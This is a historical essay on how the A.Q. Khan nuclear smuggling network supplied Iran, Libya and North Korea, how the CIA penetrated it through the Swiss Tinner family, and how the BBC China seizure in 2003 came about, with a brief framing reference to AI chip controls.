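# The Break-up of the A.Q. Khan Nuclear Network, the Proliferation Security Initiative, and the Comparison with AI

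## The Khan network: what it sold, to whom, and how it was organised

The Khan network was a loose group of Pakistani, European, Asian and African suppliers and middlemen around the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan (1936–2021). From the 1980s until 2003 it sold uranium enrichment equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and it also gave Libya the drawings of a nuclear weapon. It broke up within a few months. In October 2003 American, British, German and Italian authorities diverted the BBC China, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya renounced its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

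In 2003 the United States and a group of other governments began the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), a voluntary arrangement under which states cooperate to interdict weapons-related cargo, or stop it in transit. They can board or divert the transport, seize the cargo at customs, or refuse a licence or overflight. Both the break-up of the Khan network and the PSI now come up in debates about artificial intelligence, where governments face the smuggling of AI chips (the specialised processors that train and run advanced models) and the spread of dangerous models.

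### Enrichment and the rules around it

Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the lighter form of the metal, which sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. A gas centrifuge does this by spinning uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a compound that turns to gas when warmed, at very high speed. The heavier molecules move outwards, leaving the gas near the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine achieves very little, so a plant joins many of them in chains called cascades, and a weapons programme needs thousands. Gordon Corera, then the BBC's security correspondent, explained in the Carnegie Council's *Shopping for Bombs* (2006) that this creates a political difficulty, because the centrifuges that enrich uranium to around 5 per cent for power stations can carry on until they have made weapons material.

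A country may therefore lawfully own centrifuges, provided it opens them to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is linked to the UN. The agency's traditional inspections checked what a state had declared but were poor at finding what it had hidden. Albright and Hinderstein (2005) point out in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* that the agency also received little information about what countries bought and sold abroad.

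Export controls are a second barrier. These national rules require a licence to send listed goods or knowledge abroad, and the main exporting countries coordinate their lists through the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Dual-use goods, which have both industrial and weapons uses, are the hardest for licensing officers to judge, because a pump or a lathe looks the same whoever ordered it. Smugglers also use transshipment, sending goods through a third country, often to hide where they came from or where they are going.

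### From Almelo to Kahuta

Khan studied in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven, and in May 1972 he took a job with FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm. FDO did research for the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriches uranium for power stations. According to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), within a week he was visiting Urenco's plant at Almelo, without official clearance but with his employers' consent. Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club* reported that his vetting consisted only of a questionnaire, on which he claimed that he would soon become a Dutch citizen.

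*Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, suggests that Khan gained access to centrifuge secrets by accident and then exploited that access, whereas the usual story is of a spy stealing them. Through a misunderstanding, he received secret Urenco papers though he was cleared only for "restricted" material. He spent 16 days translating documents on the German centrifuge meant for Almelo. He took papers home, where his wife helped with the translation, and staff saw him carrying a writing pad in the production area. Nothing in the file suggests that he arrived in 1972 intending to steal.

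India's defeat of Pakistan in December 1971 and its test of a nuclear device on 18 May 1974 gave Khan a reason to offer Pakistan his services. He wrote to the prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, that September. By Corera's account, he was told to go back and get what he could.

Khan's colleague Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, later said that Khan had asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. The Dutch interior ministry, in *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), accepts as established that Veerman telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously in 1975 to report a foreign colleague, and called again when he saw no action. In September 1976 he told the company's directors about his suspicions, with an officer of the Dutch security service present. FDO dismissed him in 1978.

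By then Khan had long since left for Pakistan. FDO had moved him off enrichment work in October 1975, and he left on 15 December. According to Laufer, he took copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. The contacts mattered as much as the blueprints because Pakistan had little industry of its own and would have to buy almost everything.

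The legal record against Khan is thin. According to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Urenco/UCN Almelo*, a Dutch government working group could not establish beyond doubt that he had deliberately taken secret data, though it thought it plausible that Pakistan had gained sensitive knowledge through him and saved considerable time. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison, but only for two letters asking a former colleague for centrifuge information, according to the Dutch Campaign against Arms Trade's *More advanced Dutch Urenco nuclear technology leaked to Pakistan, Iran and Libya* (2005). An appeal court overturned the sentence in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons. The physical evidence is stronger. When IAEA inspectors entered Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in February 2003, one of them, who had worked at Urenco in the early 1970s, immediately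 recognised the design as Urenco's.

Dutch authorities considered acting against Khan twice and held back both times. Ruud Lubbers, who was economics minister in 1975 and prime minister in 1986, told Dutch radio in 2005 that the CIA had asked for restraint in both years because it wanted to learn more by watching Khan, as Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005) reported. Laufer also describes two American interventions but dates them to the late 1970s and early 1980s. The Dutch justice minister denied that the files showed any American influence, but in a January 2006 debate a member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, noted that the minister had later admitted that Khan's criminal file had disappeared. Lubbers's account is probably right in substance, because he took part in the conversations he described and had nothing obvious to gain from the story, but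 the papers that might have settled the dates are missing.

### A buying network changes direction

In July 1976 Bhutto gave Khan his own enrichment programme, which first enriched uranium in April 1978, at Kahuta near Islamabad. Khan's buyers went to Urenco's suppliers and overpaid. In an example Corera invents, a buyer offers $1,500 for a part quoted at $1,000, and the seller understands that the deal is profitable and that he had better keep quiet. Some suppliers were old friends of Khan's. Henk Slebos, who had studied with him at Delft, sold him electronics, construction materials and, in a phrase quoted in *Project Butter Factory* (Slijper 2007), "all kinds of things that were not forbidden to deal in".

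The flow began to reverse in the mid-1980s. Pakistan was replacing its first centrifuge model with a faster one, which left Khan with surplus machines and parts. (Pakistan calls the two models P-1 and P-2, while the IAEA's reports on Libya call them L-1 and L-2.) Khan also reportedly began to order twice as many components as Pakistan needed. The European dealers had profited from one customer and were ready to sell to others. Western intelligence services were watching Khan's purchases for Pakistan but seem to have missed entirely that he had started selling.

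Khan's motives are harder to determine than the dealers'. Albright and Hinderstein list money, pan-Islamism and hostility to Western controls on nuclear technology. Corera gives most weight to the hostility, reasoning sensibly that Khan could have grown rich on kickbacks from Pakistan's own programme without the risks of exporting.

### The customers

Iran was the first major buyer. In 1987, in a Dubai hotel room, Iranian officials paid about $3 million for a set of centrifuge designs. They struggled to buy the parts themselves and returned to the network around 1993. The next delivery went through B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who had met Khan while selling air conditioning to his laboratory. Tahir told Malaysian police that in 1994 or 1995 he forwarded two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran, and that the Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, delivered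 in two briefcases (Inspector General of Police, Malaysia, 2004). *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) reports that Iran acknowledged 13 meetings with the network between 1994 and 1999. The outline of these dealings is well established, but the contents of each delivery are less certain because the evidence is largely what Iran chose to admit. Iran denies that it received any weapon design.

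North Korea is the worst documented of the three. Khan's laboratory worked with the country on missiles from 1992, and Khan visited at least 13 times. Analysts suspect that he bartered centrifuges for missile technology, perhaps from 1997. Daniel Salisbury, in RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), estimates that North Korea received around two dozen centrifuges and some measuring equipment in about 2000. North Korea at first denied having any centrifuges, but in 2010 an American scientist visited a plant there that appeared to have about 2,000 running.

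No other approach is known to have led to a deal. In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, an intermediary offered Iraqi intelligence, in Khan's name, a weapon design and help with enrichment. Iraq's weapons scientists feared a sting. UN inspectors found the Iraqi memo about the offer in 1995. Syria and Egypt reportedly received offers too.

Libya is by far the best documented customer, because after December 2003 it opened its sites, staff and payment records to inspectors. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) calls Libya's account of its L-2 purchases "consistent" with the agency's findings, which means that all the available information agrees with it. It calls Libya's account of an earlier deal in 1991 only "not inconsistent", which means that the agency had too little information to confirm the account but no credible information against it.

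### The Libyan order

Khan met a senior Libyan official in January 1984, described what a centrifuge programme would require, and offered to sell the technology. The official thought this would demand too much of Libya's skilled workforce and industry, and Libya declined. Tahir later told the Malaysian police that Libya first made contact in 1997, and Libya left the early meetings out of the timeline it gave inspectors in 2003. The IAEA learned of them only in early 2007, from members of the network.

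Talks with Libya resumed in 1989. By January 1991 Libya had received L-1 drawings and some components, but no complete machine, and thought the information was worth less than it had paid. The Security Council's 1992 embargo then stopped the deal. Much of the equipment meant for Libya stayed in storage in Dubai, where Iranian scientists saw it and received some of it.

Libya approached the network again in 1995, this time for the L-2. It first received Pakistani surplus in 1997, consisting of 20 assembled L-1 centrifuges and components for 200 more. Two sample L-2 centrifuges followed in September 2000. Libya then ordered 5,000 L-2 machines, and later raised the order to 10,000, along with piping, vacuum equipment, drive systems and feed stations. An L-2 has roughly 100 different components, so the order came to about a million parts. Albright and Hinderstein calculate that the plant could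 have enriched enough uranium for about 10 weapons a year. They describe it as a turnkey facility, one that the supplier hands over ready to run, which normally only governments or large corporations can provide.

The network also delivered about 2 tonnes of UF6 (the two sides had discussed 20), a precision workshop where Libya could make its own centrifuge parts, and weapon documents. How much Libya paid is uncertain. Salisbury repeats a story from the memoirs of George Tenet, CIA director at the time. Tenet had believed the price was $100 million until the Libyans said they had thought it was $200 million.

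The network filled such an order much as a contractor would. The IAEA found that the know-how came from one source, while intermediaries coordinated the deliveries and subcontracted the manufacturing. The agency lists 13 countries, including Pakistan, that supplied components and equipment. The table shows the main points in the supply chain, as Albright and Hinderstein, the IAEA and the Malaysian police describe them.

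| Place | Contribution to the Libyan programme |
|---|---|
| Pakistan | Designs, used L-1 centrifuges, two sample L-2 centrifuges |
| Malaysia | Stationary aluminium parts, about 15 per cent of all the components |
| Turkey | Motors and power supplies, assembled from imported sub-components |
| South Africa | Equipment to feed UF6 into the centrifuges and withdraw it |
| Spain and Italy | Machine tools and a furnace for the Libyan workshop |
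| Dubai | Storage, repackaging and onward shipment |

L-2 centrifuge parts began to arrive in quantity in December 2002. A year later Libya still had no rotating parts, so it could not complete a single centrifuge from the order. The South African company had tried to make the rotors and failed. One of the two sample machines was unfit to run on UF6. Albright and Hinderstein nonetheless thought in 2005 that Libya could have assembled the plant in four or five years. Salisbury reports a more sceptical view, that Libya lacked the capacity to absorb what it had bought, much of which barely left its packing crates. The missing rotors and the crated parts support the sceptical view of Libya, but they are weaker evidence of what a buyer with better engineers, such as Iran, could have done with the same deliveries.

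### Who was in charge

Tahir told the Malaysian police that this was "a loose network, without a rigid hierarchy", with no head or deputy head. He had a motive to say so, since he was the obvious candidate for deputy. Albright and Hinderstein, however, describe a network "headed by" Khan and report that investigators saw Tahir as its chief organiser and "money man".

Still, some evidence supports Tahir. Khan was not present for the 1987 Iranian deal and received less than a quarter of the proceeds. European businessmen seem to have driven that sale, and Corera regards Khan as in effect their dealmaker. The middlemen Tahir named to the Inspector General of Police also ran their own firms, and several had dealt with Khan since the 1980s or before. Tahir said a British businessman drew up the layout of the Libyan workshop and arranged for Libyan technicians to train in Spain. The Swiss engineer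 Friedrich Tinner, whose family later informed for the CIA, found manufacturers in Europe. A German tried and failed to obtain pipes in South Africa that Libya had already paid for.

People who worked this way were more Khan's contractors than his subordinates, but none of them could have replaced him. He had the designs, access to Pakistan's discarded machines, and a reputation that gave him access in Tripoli and Tehran. He attended the meetings for the Libyan deal himself, in Istanbul, Casablanca and Dubai. The IAEA described the know-how as coming from "one source", a term that probably describes his position better than "head".

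The extent of the Pakistani state's support for Khan is still disputed. He claimed sole responsibility in 2004, but many experts doubted this. Corera judges that Khan acted largely alone over Libya but that officials knew roughly about the barter with North Korea. This seems the most likely reading, because military personnel travelled with him to Pyongyang.

### Why export controls missed the parts

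Licensing officers in the 1990s looked mainly for recognisable nuclear goods on their way to suspect countries. Few shipments for the Libyan order fitted that description, and no exporter along the way needed to write "Libya" or "centrifuge" on a form. A workshop would import metal, tools and sub-components, make its one part, and send it to Dubai under a false end-user certificate, in which the buyer states who will use the goods and for what. The network then repackaged the part in Dubai and shipped it to Libya.

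The materials raised no alarm because many of them were not on any export-control list. The Malaysian factory bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from a German company's subsidiary in Singapore, and none of it required a licence. Some of the machine tools for the Libyan workshop were also not on the dual-use lists. Albright and Hinderstein explain that these tools were still good enough because the network supplied detailed manufacturing instructions with them.

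The network also benefited from where it operated. Malaysia did not belong to the NSG, and its authorities had little reason to suspect a local engineering firm of making centrifuge parts. South Africa and Turkey did belong, but their membership helped the network because companies there could import from other member states with essentially no check on the end use. Dubai's free zone imposed few meaningful controls, and most of the items that inspectors later found in Libya had passed through it, some more than once.

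Some countries, including the United States, already had a "catch-all" rule, which lets officials refuse an unlisted export if they believe it may be meant for a nuclear weapons programme. The NSG agreed only in May 2004 that every member should adopt one. Such a rule would have helped only where an official had grounds for suspicion, and the parts themselves gave very little. Malaysian police showed photographs of the components from the BBC China to experts at the country's nuclear licensing board and its nuclear research institute, who could not confirm what the parts were. The board replied that they could have fitted many industrial or household devices. The police concluded that people could recognise the network's goods only if they already knew the network existed.

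## How intelligence services got inside the network

Customs officers could recognise the network's goods only if they already knew about the network, so governments had to learn about it from within. The CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, did so between the mid-1990s and 2003. The CIA posed as a supplier and sent traffickers equipment altered to fail. A family of Swiss engineers working on the Libyan order informed for both services. The earlier the family began informing, the more the two services would have known while the deliveries continued.

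### Posing as suppliers

James Lawler, a CIA officer from 1980 to 2005, led the American team. The Statesman's *How the CIA dismantled AQ Khan’s nuclear network* summarises his November 2025 interview with the Indian news agency ANI about the team's methods. In 1994 he returned to headquarters with orders to find ways into nuclear supply chains. He concluded "I need to become a proliferator", taking as his model the Trust, a Soviet operation of the 1920s that ran a sham resistance movement to draw in real opponents.

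The CIA therefore set up companies abroad that looked like ordinary vendors of nuclear-related components. These companies could learn from a customer's orders what his programme lacked, then send him equipment that would slow or cripple the programme. Lawler says no more than ten people at headquarters worked on this full time, supported by officers abroad.

The most specific reports of tampering concern vacuum pumps. In 2005 the German magazine Focus reported that seven pumps made by Pfeiffer, which national laboratories had bought in 2000, had ended up in Iran and Libya. Later reports said the laboratories had tampered with them. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Eli Lake’s New Report and the Inadvertent Conflation of Sources* cites an official close to the IAEA who said that one pump reached Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz through a Dubai trading company. If Focus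 had the year right, the CIA may have been preparing sabotaged goods for the network's customers by 2000. The institute says it does not know whether the Swiss family had any part in the pumps.

The CIA was using the same method at the time in a separate operation. Cables from the late 1990s, which the CIA (2015) declassified for a criminal trial, describe a plan to pass Iran technical material with deliberate faults. The intermediary had to convince the Iranians that he was a genuine source of help for their weapons programme, and at that stage he did not know about the faults. The cables describe his motive as "almost purely financial".

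The cables make Lawler's description of the method believable, but they do not show how well it worked against Khan's customers. Neither Lawler nor the institute estimates how much time Iran or Libya lost. Such sabotage also depends on secrecy. The institute believes the later quarrel over the Swiss prosecution of the family revealed so many details that it alerted Iran to the doctored equipment.

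### The Tinner family

Friedrich Tinner had dealt with Khan since the mid-1970s, when he ran exports for VAT, a maker of vacuum equipment in the Swiss Rhine valley. According to Marcel Gyr's *Christoph Blochers Geheimmission in Amerika* (Neue Zürcher Zeitung, 2019), Tinner had to leave VAT after American officials told its head about these dealings, but in 1982 he founded his own firm and sold Khan more than before. Khan stayed with the family several times and invited Tinner and his wife to his daughter's wedding. Tinner's sons Urs and Marco, both mechanics, had joined the business by the time of the Libyan order.

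*Fallout*, by the American journalists Collins and Frantz, gives the fullest account of their recruitment. Late in 1999 Urs moved to Dubai to oversee the centrifuge work for Libya. A CIA case officer followed him there and eventually turned him with "sweet talk, money, and veiled threats". His father and brother were also informing by the end of 2002.

In June 2003, as the CIA prepared to close the network down, the case officer summoned all three Tinners to a hotel in Vaduz, Liechtenstein. He chose a place outside Switzerland because Swiss law bars foreign agents from operating in the country without permission and bars Swiss citizens from working for them. The questioning lasted from 16 to 25 June. The Tinners named suppliers in a dozen countries, some of whom had not known what they were supplying, and explained how the false invoices worked. They denied having helped Khan with his sales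 to Iran and North Korea, but the CIA did not fully believe them.

To check their story, a CIA team entered Marco's office on 20 June and his flat in Jenins the following night, and copied his computer files and papers. Accounts differ. Collins and Frantz write that the case officer told the Tinners about the search beforehand and made it a condition of their payment. They say he staged it as a burglary so that the family could pose as victims if the Swiss authorities found out. The Neue Zürcher Zeitung describes a secret raid to collect compromising material, which the CIA then used to press the family into cooperating. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss man secretly helped CIA in nuclear sting*, the Swiss parliament's oversight committee reported in 2009 that six agents had approached Marco with what they called a search warrant, and that they "got Marco Tinner to cooperate" at that time.

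Collins and Frantz's version fits the other evidence best. The Tinners' trial in 2012 showed that their contract with the CIA was dated 18 June, three days before the search of the flat, so their cooperation cannot have begun with the search. The committee's version may be based partly on the cover story.

### What the CIA paid

In the contract, Big Black River Technologies, a CIA front company, promised the Tinner family one million dollars. The company's address was three blocks from the White House, according to a New York Times article that The Velvet Rocket's *In Nuclear Net’s Undoing, a Web of Shadowy Deals* (2009) reproduces. Collins and Frantz say the address was only a mail drop and that the case officer had paid the Tinners about $100,000 in the preceding months.

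Albright and Rietz attended the court hearing and describe it in *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case*. Friedrich testified that the CIA had also paid a daily rate and fees, and had bought goods that the family had made for the network and could no longer sell. These included specialised valves, of which the family had an order for 1,500, worth up to three million Swiss francs. Nobody disclosed what the CIA paid.

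The judges traced 25.6 million francs of income to the Tinners, 22.5 million of it from B.S.A. Tahir, Khan's chief organiser in Dubai. They found 800,000 francs from Big Black River, credited between December 2003 and January 2004, which may have been in addition to the million dollars. StrategyPage's *The Conning Khan Caper Revealed* (2008) puts the CIA's total at $10 million, but the judges traced only 3.1 million francs from everyone other than Tahir. That figure could be right only if the family hid most of the CIA's money. The judges suspected hidden funds but could not establish how much, if anything, was missing.

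### When the spying began

American officials told the New York Times in 2008 that the CIA had recruited Urs in 2000 (quoted in Emptywheel, *We Have Met The WMD Terrorists, And They Are US*). He then persuaded his father and brother to join him, according to AFP's summary of the same article (Space War, *CIA used Swiss to thwart foreign nuclear programs*).

Friedrich gave the court a different account. He said that he alone had made the first contact with the CIA and had brought his sons in afterwards, and his answers gave the impression that this began in 2003. Urs did not contradict him. David Albright, who has followed the network closely, has given both dates. According to a 2008 Guardian report quoted in a Daily Kos post, he dated the recruitment of Urs to 1999 to 2000. In June of that year, Albright (2008) wrote in *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* that the CIA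 had pressed the family into service "most likely in 2003". He did not rule out earlier contact with Urs, but found no support for the view that Urs had given substantial, continuing help by then.

If the early date is right, the CIA had an informant in the Dubai operation at about the time Libya received its two sample L-2 centrifuges, in September 2000. The agency could then have followed the order for 10,000 machines almost from the start, and it chose to let each later delivery go ahead. If the late date is right, the CIA had to rely on its front companies, tracked shipments and any other sources it had until the order was well advanced. It got the family's list of suppliers only about four months before the seizure of the centrifuge parts on the BBC China, so much of the delay would have come from not knowing enough to act.

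Both the American government and the Tinners had reasons to say that the family began helping the CIA early. The American government was pressing Switzerland to treat the Tinners leniently, and a longer period of service strengthened that case. The Tinners wanted credit for their help, and the Institute for Science and International Security says they often encouraged exaggerated accounts of it. Friedrich's testimony is more credible because the later date he gave weakened his own plea. It is still not conclusive, because the family refused to describe its work for the CIA in any detail.

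Collins and Frantz's version is consistent with most of this. They had travel records and papers from the Tinners' files, though they concede that some dates remain unclear. The CIA probably had some contact with Urs from about 2000 and received useful help from the whole family by late 2002. The June 2003 contract then put an existing arrangement in writing. The largest gap in the story is how much Urs passed on in the first two years.

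### How far to trust the insiders

Courts have settled a few points. Switzerland's Federal Court noted in a 2010 ruling that the Tinners had also worked for the United States (Lewis 2010, *Tinner Tidbit*). The Tinners pleaded guilty in 2012 to knowingly helping Libya's nuclear weapons effort from the late 1990s until June 2003. The evidence for the contract is Friedrich's testimony, supported by the payments from Big Black River.

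The evidence that Urs was recruited in 2000 is much weaker, because it comes mainly from unnamed officials. Two of his best-known exploits are known only from press reports and his own account. He said on Swiss television in 2009 that he had tipped off the CIA about the 2003 shipment to Libya and sabotaged equipment so that it would break down on first use. The New York Times had already reported that the Tinners helped the CIA sabotage equipment bound for Libya and Iran, and in early 2005 Focus had connected Urs with the BBC China, according to Arms Control Wonk (2006). MI6's part is the hardest to describe. The American attorney general told the Swiss justice minister in 2006 that the Tinners had been valuable informants for MI6 as well as the CIA, but nothing comparable to the Big Black River contract has emerged on the British side.

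The Swiss judges said the Tinner family had not shown that its cooperation contributed significantly to ending the network. They thought the family had acted mainly out of fear and a need for money at a time when Tahir was slow to pay. By the time of their judgment, the Swiss government had destroyed most of the seized files, and the investigating magistrate never saw the one folder known to describe the family's work for the CIA. The family's failure to prove its contribution therefore does not show that it did little.

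Lawler has his own interest in the story. According to OODA Loop, he headed the CIA's Khan team, won one of the agency's Trailblazer Awards in 2007 and received a note of praise from CIA director George Tenet. A biography from the University of Texas's Intelligence Studies Project notes that he now writes spy novels, including one about Iran's nuclear weapons programme. Stein (2023), in *How Sick is the Spying Game*, reports that Lawler likes to tell audiences he had to be a sociopath to succeed.

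Lawler's account may also be less independent of the others than it looks. He says his colleagues called him "Mad Dog", and Collins and Frantz give the same nickname to the officer who recruited Urs. If he is that officer, parts of their book may rely on his memory too. He is most credible when he admits failure, as when he says the CIA was "very slow" to respond to Khan's exports.

### Watching and stopping

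Tenet described the same years more favourably in a February 2004 speech at Georgetown University, quoted in *Pakistan Aided Iran With Centrifuge Technology* (Kerr, 2004). He spoke of an "unrelenting effort" that had "tagged the proliferators" across four continents. But he also said the effort had confirmed that the network "was delivering" centrifuges, so the CIA had been watching while at least some of the goods went out.

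Officials in Washington argued repeatedly about when to act. According to Collins and Frantz, the CIA and its supporters always asked for more time. They wanted to identify the whole network so that they could close it all at once, because any supplier or customer they missed could restart the trade. They also needed a case that Pakistan could not dismiss, since Khan was a national hero there. Tenet eventually presented Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, with evidence that met this need.

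Another argument for patience was that diplomatic requests had already failed. In March 1979 the American embassy in Bern asked Switzerland to stop its firms from supplying Pakistan's nuclear programme. The Neue Zürcher Zeitung found that Swiss officials approved some export applications despite serious misgivings. Germany also rebuffed American protests. A government that told an ally about a suspect firm could easily fail to stop the trade and also lose its ability to monitor the firm.

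The harm done by waiting depends on when the intelligence services began watching Khan. The CIA had known of him since 1975 and, by Collins and Frantz's account, had heard by 1988 that he was dealing with Iran. This conflicts with the common view that Western services entirely missed that he had begun selling. Both can be partly right if the CIA received the report but did not take it seriously. Collins and Frantz say the agency thought Iran was unlikely to master the technology, and Lawler says his colleagues "did not imagine" Khan would become an exporter. The table therefore starts in 1994, when Lawler received his assignment.

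| Date | What reached the customer | The CIA's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 or 1995 | Iran: two containers of used centrifuges | Lawler was just beginning |
| 1997 | Libya: 20 assembled L-1 centrifuges and components for 200 more | No Tinner was yet informing, on any account |
| About 2000 | North Korea: around two dozen centrifuges | Urs Tinner was an informant, if the early date is right |
| September 2000 | Libya: two sample L-2 centrifuges | The same |
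| By 2003 | Libya: about 2 tonnes of UF6, workshop equipment and weapon documents | The dates of the deliveries decide what the CIA could have known |
| From December 2002 | Libya: L-2 parts in quantity | The whole family was informing according to Collins and Frantz, and probably none of it according to Friedrich's testimony |

The CIA defends itself mainly by pointing to the outcome. Its spokesman told AFP in 2008 that the disruption of the network was "a genuine and very significant intelligence success". Lawler attributes the earlier slowness to a shortage of resources and to competing crises, such as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and says that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons became a central priority only in the 1990s.

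Collins and Frantz reply that the CIA acted far too late. By their account, it had good chances to intervene in 1975 and around 1988, when Washington could have pressed Pakistan to restrain Khan. Presidents Reagan and Bush were unwilling to do so while they needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, so the agency was not solely to blame. In Congress, Edward Royce opened a May 2006 hearing on the network by saying that it had helped create two of the gravest security threats facing the West, one of them North Korea (House Committee on International Relations, *The A.Q. Khan Network*, 2006).

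The defence is fairly strong for Libya. It never received the rotors, and inspectors eventually removed or accounted for what had been delivered. But the CIA could not have known in 2000 that Libya would give up its programme. The defence is much weaker for Iran and North Korea, which kept what they had bought and learned from it.

The long wait also may not have produced the knowledge of the network that was supposed to justify it. Much of the detail about suppliers came from nine days of questioning and two nights of copying in June 2003. The CIA may have needed years of contact to bring the Tinners to that hotel, but that would be a reason to recruit informants sooner and only a weak reason to let shipments pass in the meantime. The agency's knowledge also had gaps. Until the search of Marco's flat, it apparently did not know that the family had designs for a nuclear warhead.

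The team saw what looked like parts of those designs on the night of 21 June. It had orders to copy everything and take nothing, so it left behind files that anyone could send by email. Collins and Frantz argue that the CIA should have confiscated every computer and document the Tinners owned, because nothing else would have kept the designs from spreading. Confiscation would have alerted Khan's other associates and exposed an illegal operation in a friendly country. It might also have come too late, since, as Albright points out, the family probably also kept the designs elsewhere.

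## The seizure on the BBC China, October 2003

When the Tinner family gave the CIA its list of suppliers in June 2003, a small Malaysian factory was still making centrifuge parts for an order that Urs Tinner had supervised. The factory's last shipment left for Dubai by August. On 4 October, American and Italian officials removed five containers of the factory's parts from the BBC China, a German-owned freighter, at Taranto in southern Italy. The Malaysian police later traced the cargo back to the raw metal, so its history is unusually complete.

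### The factory in Shah Alam

Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, belonged to a Malaysian petroleum services group and had about 30 permanent staff at Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur. It cut, turned and milled parts for other companies. According to the Inspector General of Police, Tahir had planned in 2001 to make the centrifuge parts in Turkey with Gunas Jireh, a Turkish citizen who had once worked for Siemens. He changed his mind and offered the work to SCOPE, describing it as an order for oil and gas components. The staff believed a customer in Dubai wanted the parts for that industry.

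Urs Tinner became SCOPE's full-time technical consultant in April 2002, on Tahir's recommendation. He installed machine tools from Britain and France, buying some through his father and others through his brother Marco's Swiss company. SCOPE bought the 300 tonnes of semi-finished aluminium bars and tubes from Singapore on his advice. That was about ten tonnes per employee, but the metal needed no licence and nobody at the factory questioned the purchase.

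Urs took back the drawings whenever the factory finished a component, saying that he was protecting trade secrets, and he erased the copies on SCOPE's computer. He left in October 2003, the month of the seizure, and took his computer's hard disk and his personnel file. The police concluded that he wanted to leave no trace, but they did not mention his work for the CIA. The CIA would have had its own use for the drawings, so his behaviour is consistent with his being an informant as well as a smuggler.

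SCOPE valued the order at about 13 million ringgit, or $3.4 million at the fixed exchange rate of the time. Its records show 14 types of component, although the police elsewhere give the number as 12. Fourteen is the better figure because a report by the Institute for Science and International Security, as summarised by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, also gives it.

The police counted four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003, all to Aryash Trading Company in Dubai. They also found a delivery note dated 1 August 2002 for a consignment that Urs had redirected from one Dubai firm to another. Either SCOPE made a fifth, earlier delivery or the date on the note is wrong. The police found no document showing that SCOPE had exported anything to Libya, and believed that only Tahir and Urs knew of the arrangements for sending the parts on.

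### From Dubai to Taranto

Tahir loaded the containers onto the BBC China in Dubai. The American government kept the operation secret until the last day of 2003, when officials confirmed a report in the Wall Street Journal. They told reporters that American and British intelligence had discovered the shipment in late September, according to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya’s hand* (2003). They also said that Libya's continuing interest in nuclear arms had surprised Washington. The CIA, at least, cannot have been very surprised, because it had spent nine days in June questioning the Tinners about their work for the network. The officials may have claimed surprise to protect their informants.

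Accounts of who revealed the shipment differ. Urs Tinner later claimed that he had, and the journalist Ron Suskind gave the same account in a book that Arms Control Wonk discussed in 2006. IAEA officials believed that Gaddafi himself had told the Americans about it as a show of good faith, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UK, US agents let nuclear parts slip past to Libya* (2004).

Urs is the more likely source, since he knew what the factory had made and where in Dubai it had gone, but he may not have been the only one. Daniel Salisbury, writing for RUSI, repeats an account in which the authorities at Taranto already had the numbers of the containers they wanted. Those numbers probably came from someone who had seen the loading in Dubai or its paperwork, and Urs was working in Malaysia at the time.

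The ship had passed through the Suez Canal and was less than two days from Libya when it changed course. The Americans had informed the German government, which contacted the Hamburg shipping company, BBC Chartering and Logistic. A US Navy ship escorted the freighter to port, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* (2004). Salisbury writes that American and Italian officials told the captain which containers to unload, and US military trucks took them to a guarded warehouse nearby. The authorities then released the ship, which sailed on to Libya.

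Early reports credited different governments with the seizure. DW wrote that American and British agents had seized the ship. President Bush, in remarks quoted in the American socialist newspaper The Militant, said that German and Italian authorities had stopped it. These accounts describe different parts of one operation, in which the Americans and British supplied the intelligence, the Germans secured the owner's help, and the Italians had the legal authority to search.

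### Why nobody had to board by force

On the high seas, normally only a ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, has authority over it. At a hearing published as the House Committee on International Relations' *Proliferation Security Initiative* (2005), Congressman Brad Sherman said that even if the United States knew a ship in international waters was carrying centrifuges to Iran, it could not lawfully board without the flag state's agreement. Otherwise, he said, it would have to wait for the ship to enter a friendly country's waters and get that country's permission.

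The BBC China flew the flag of Antigua and Barbuda. Stephen Rademaker, the assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, told the same hearing how the governments had avoided the problem. The German government asked the owners to direct the ship into an Italian port, where customs officers could search it under their ordinary powers.

Salisbury calls the ship German-flagged, but Rademaker is more likely to be right because his explanation centred on the difference between the ship's flag and its owner. If Germany had been the flag state, it could simply have consented to a boarding. Rademaker did not name the Italian law under which customs kept the goods. The American officials said the cargo was missing from the ship's manifest, which would have given customs an obvious reason to hold it.

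None of these steps required the PSI, which had begun that May and gave its members no new legal powers (Boese 2005, *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*). They required a cooperative shipowner and a friendly port on the way, and the network's other deliveries often had neither. Tahir told the Malaysian police that the used centrifuges for Iran had left Dubai on a merchant ship owned by an Iranian company, and that Khan had told him centrifuges and UF6 were flown to Libya directly from Pakistan.

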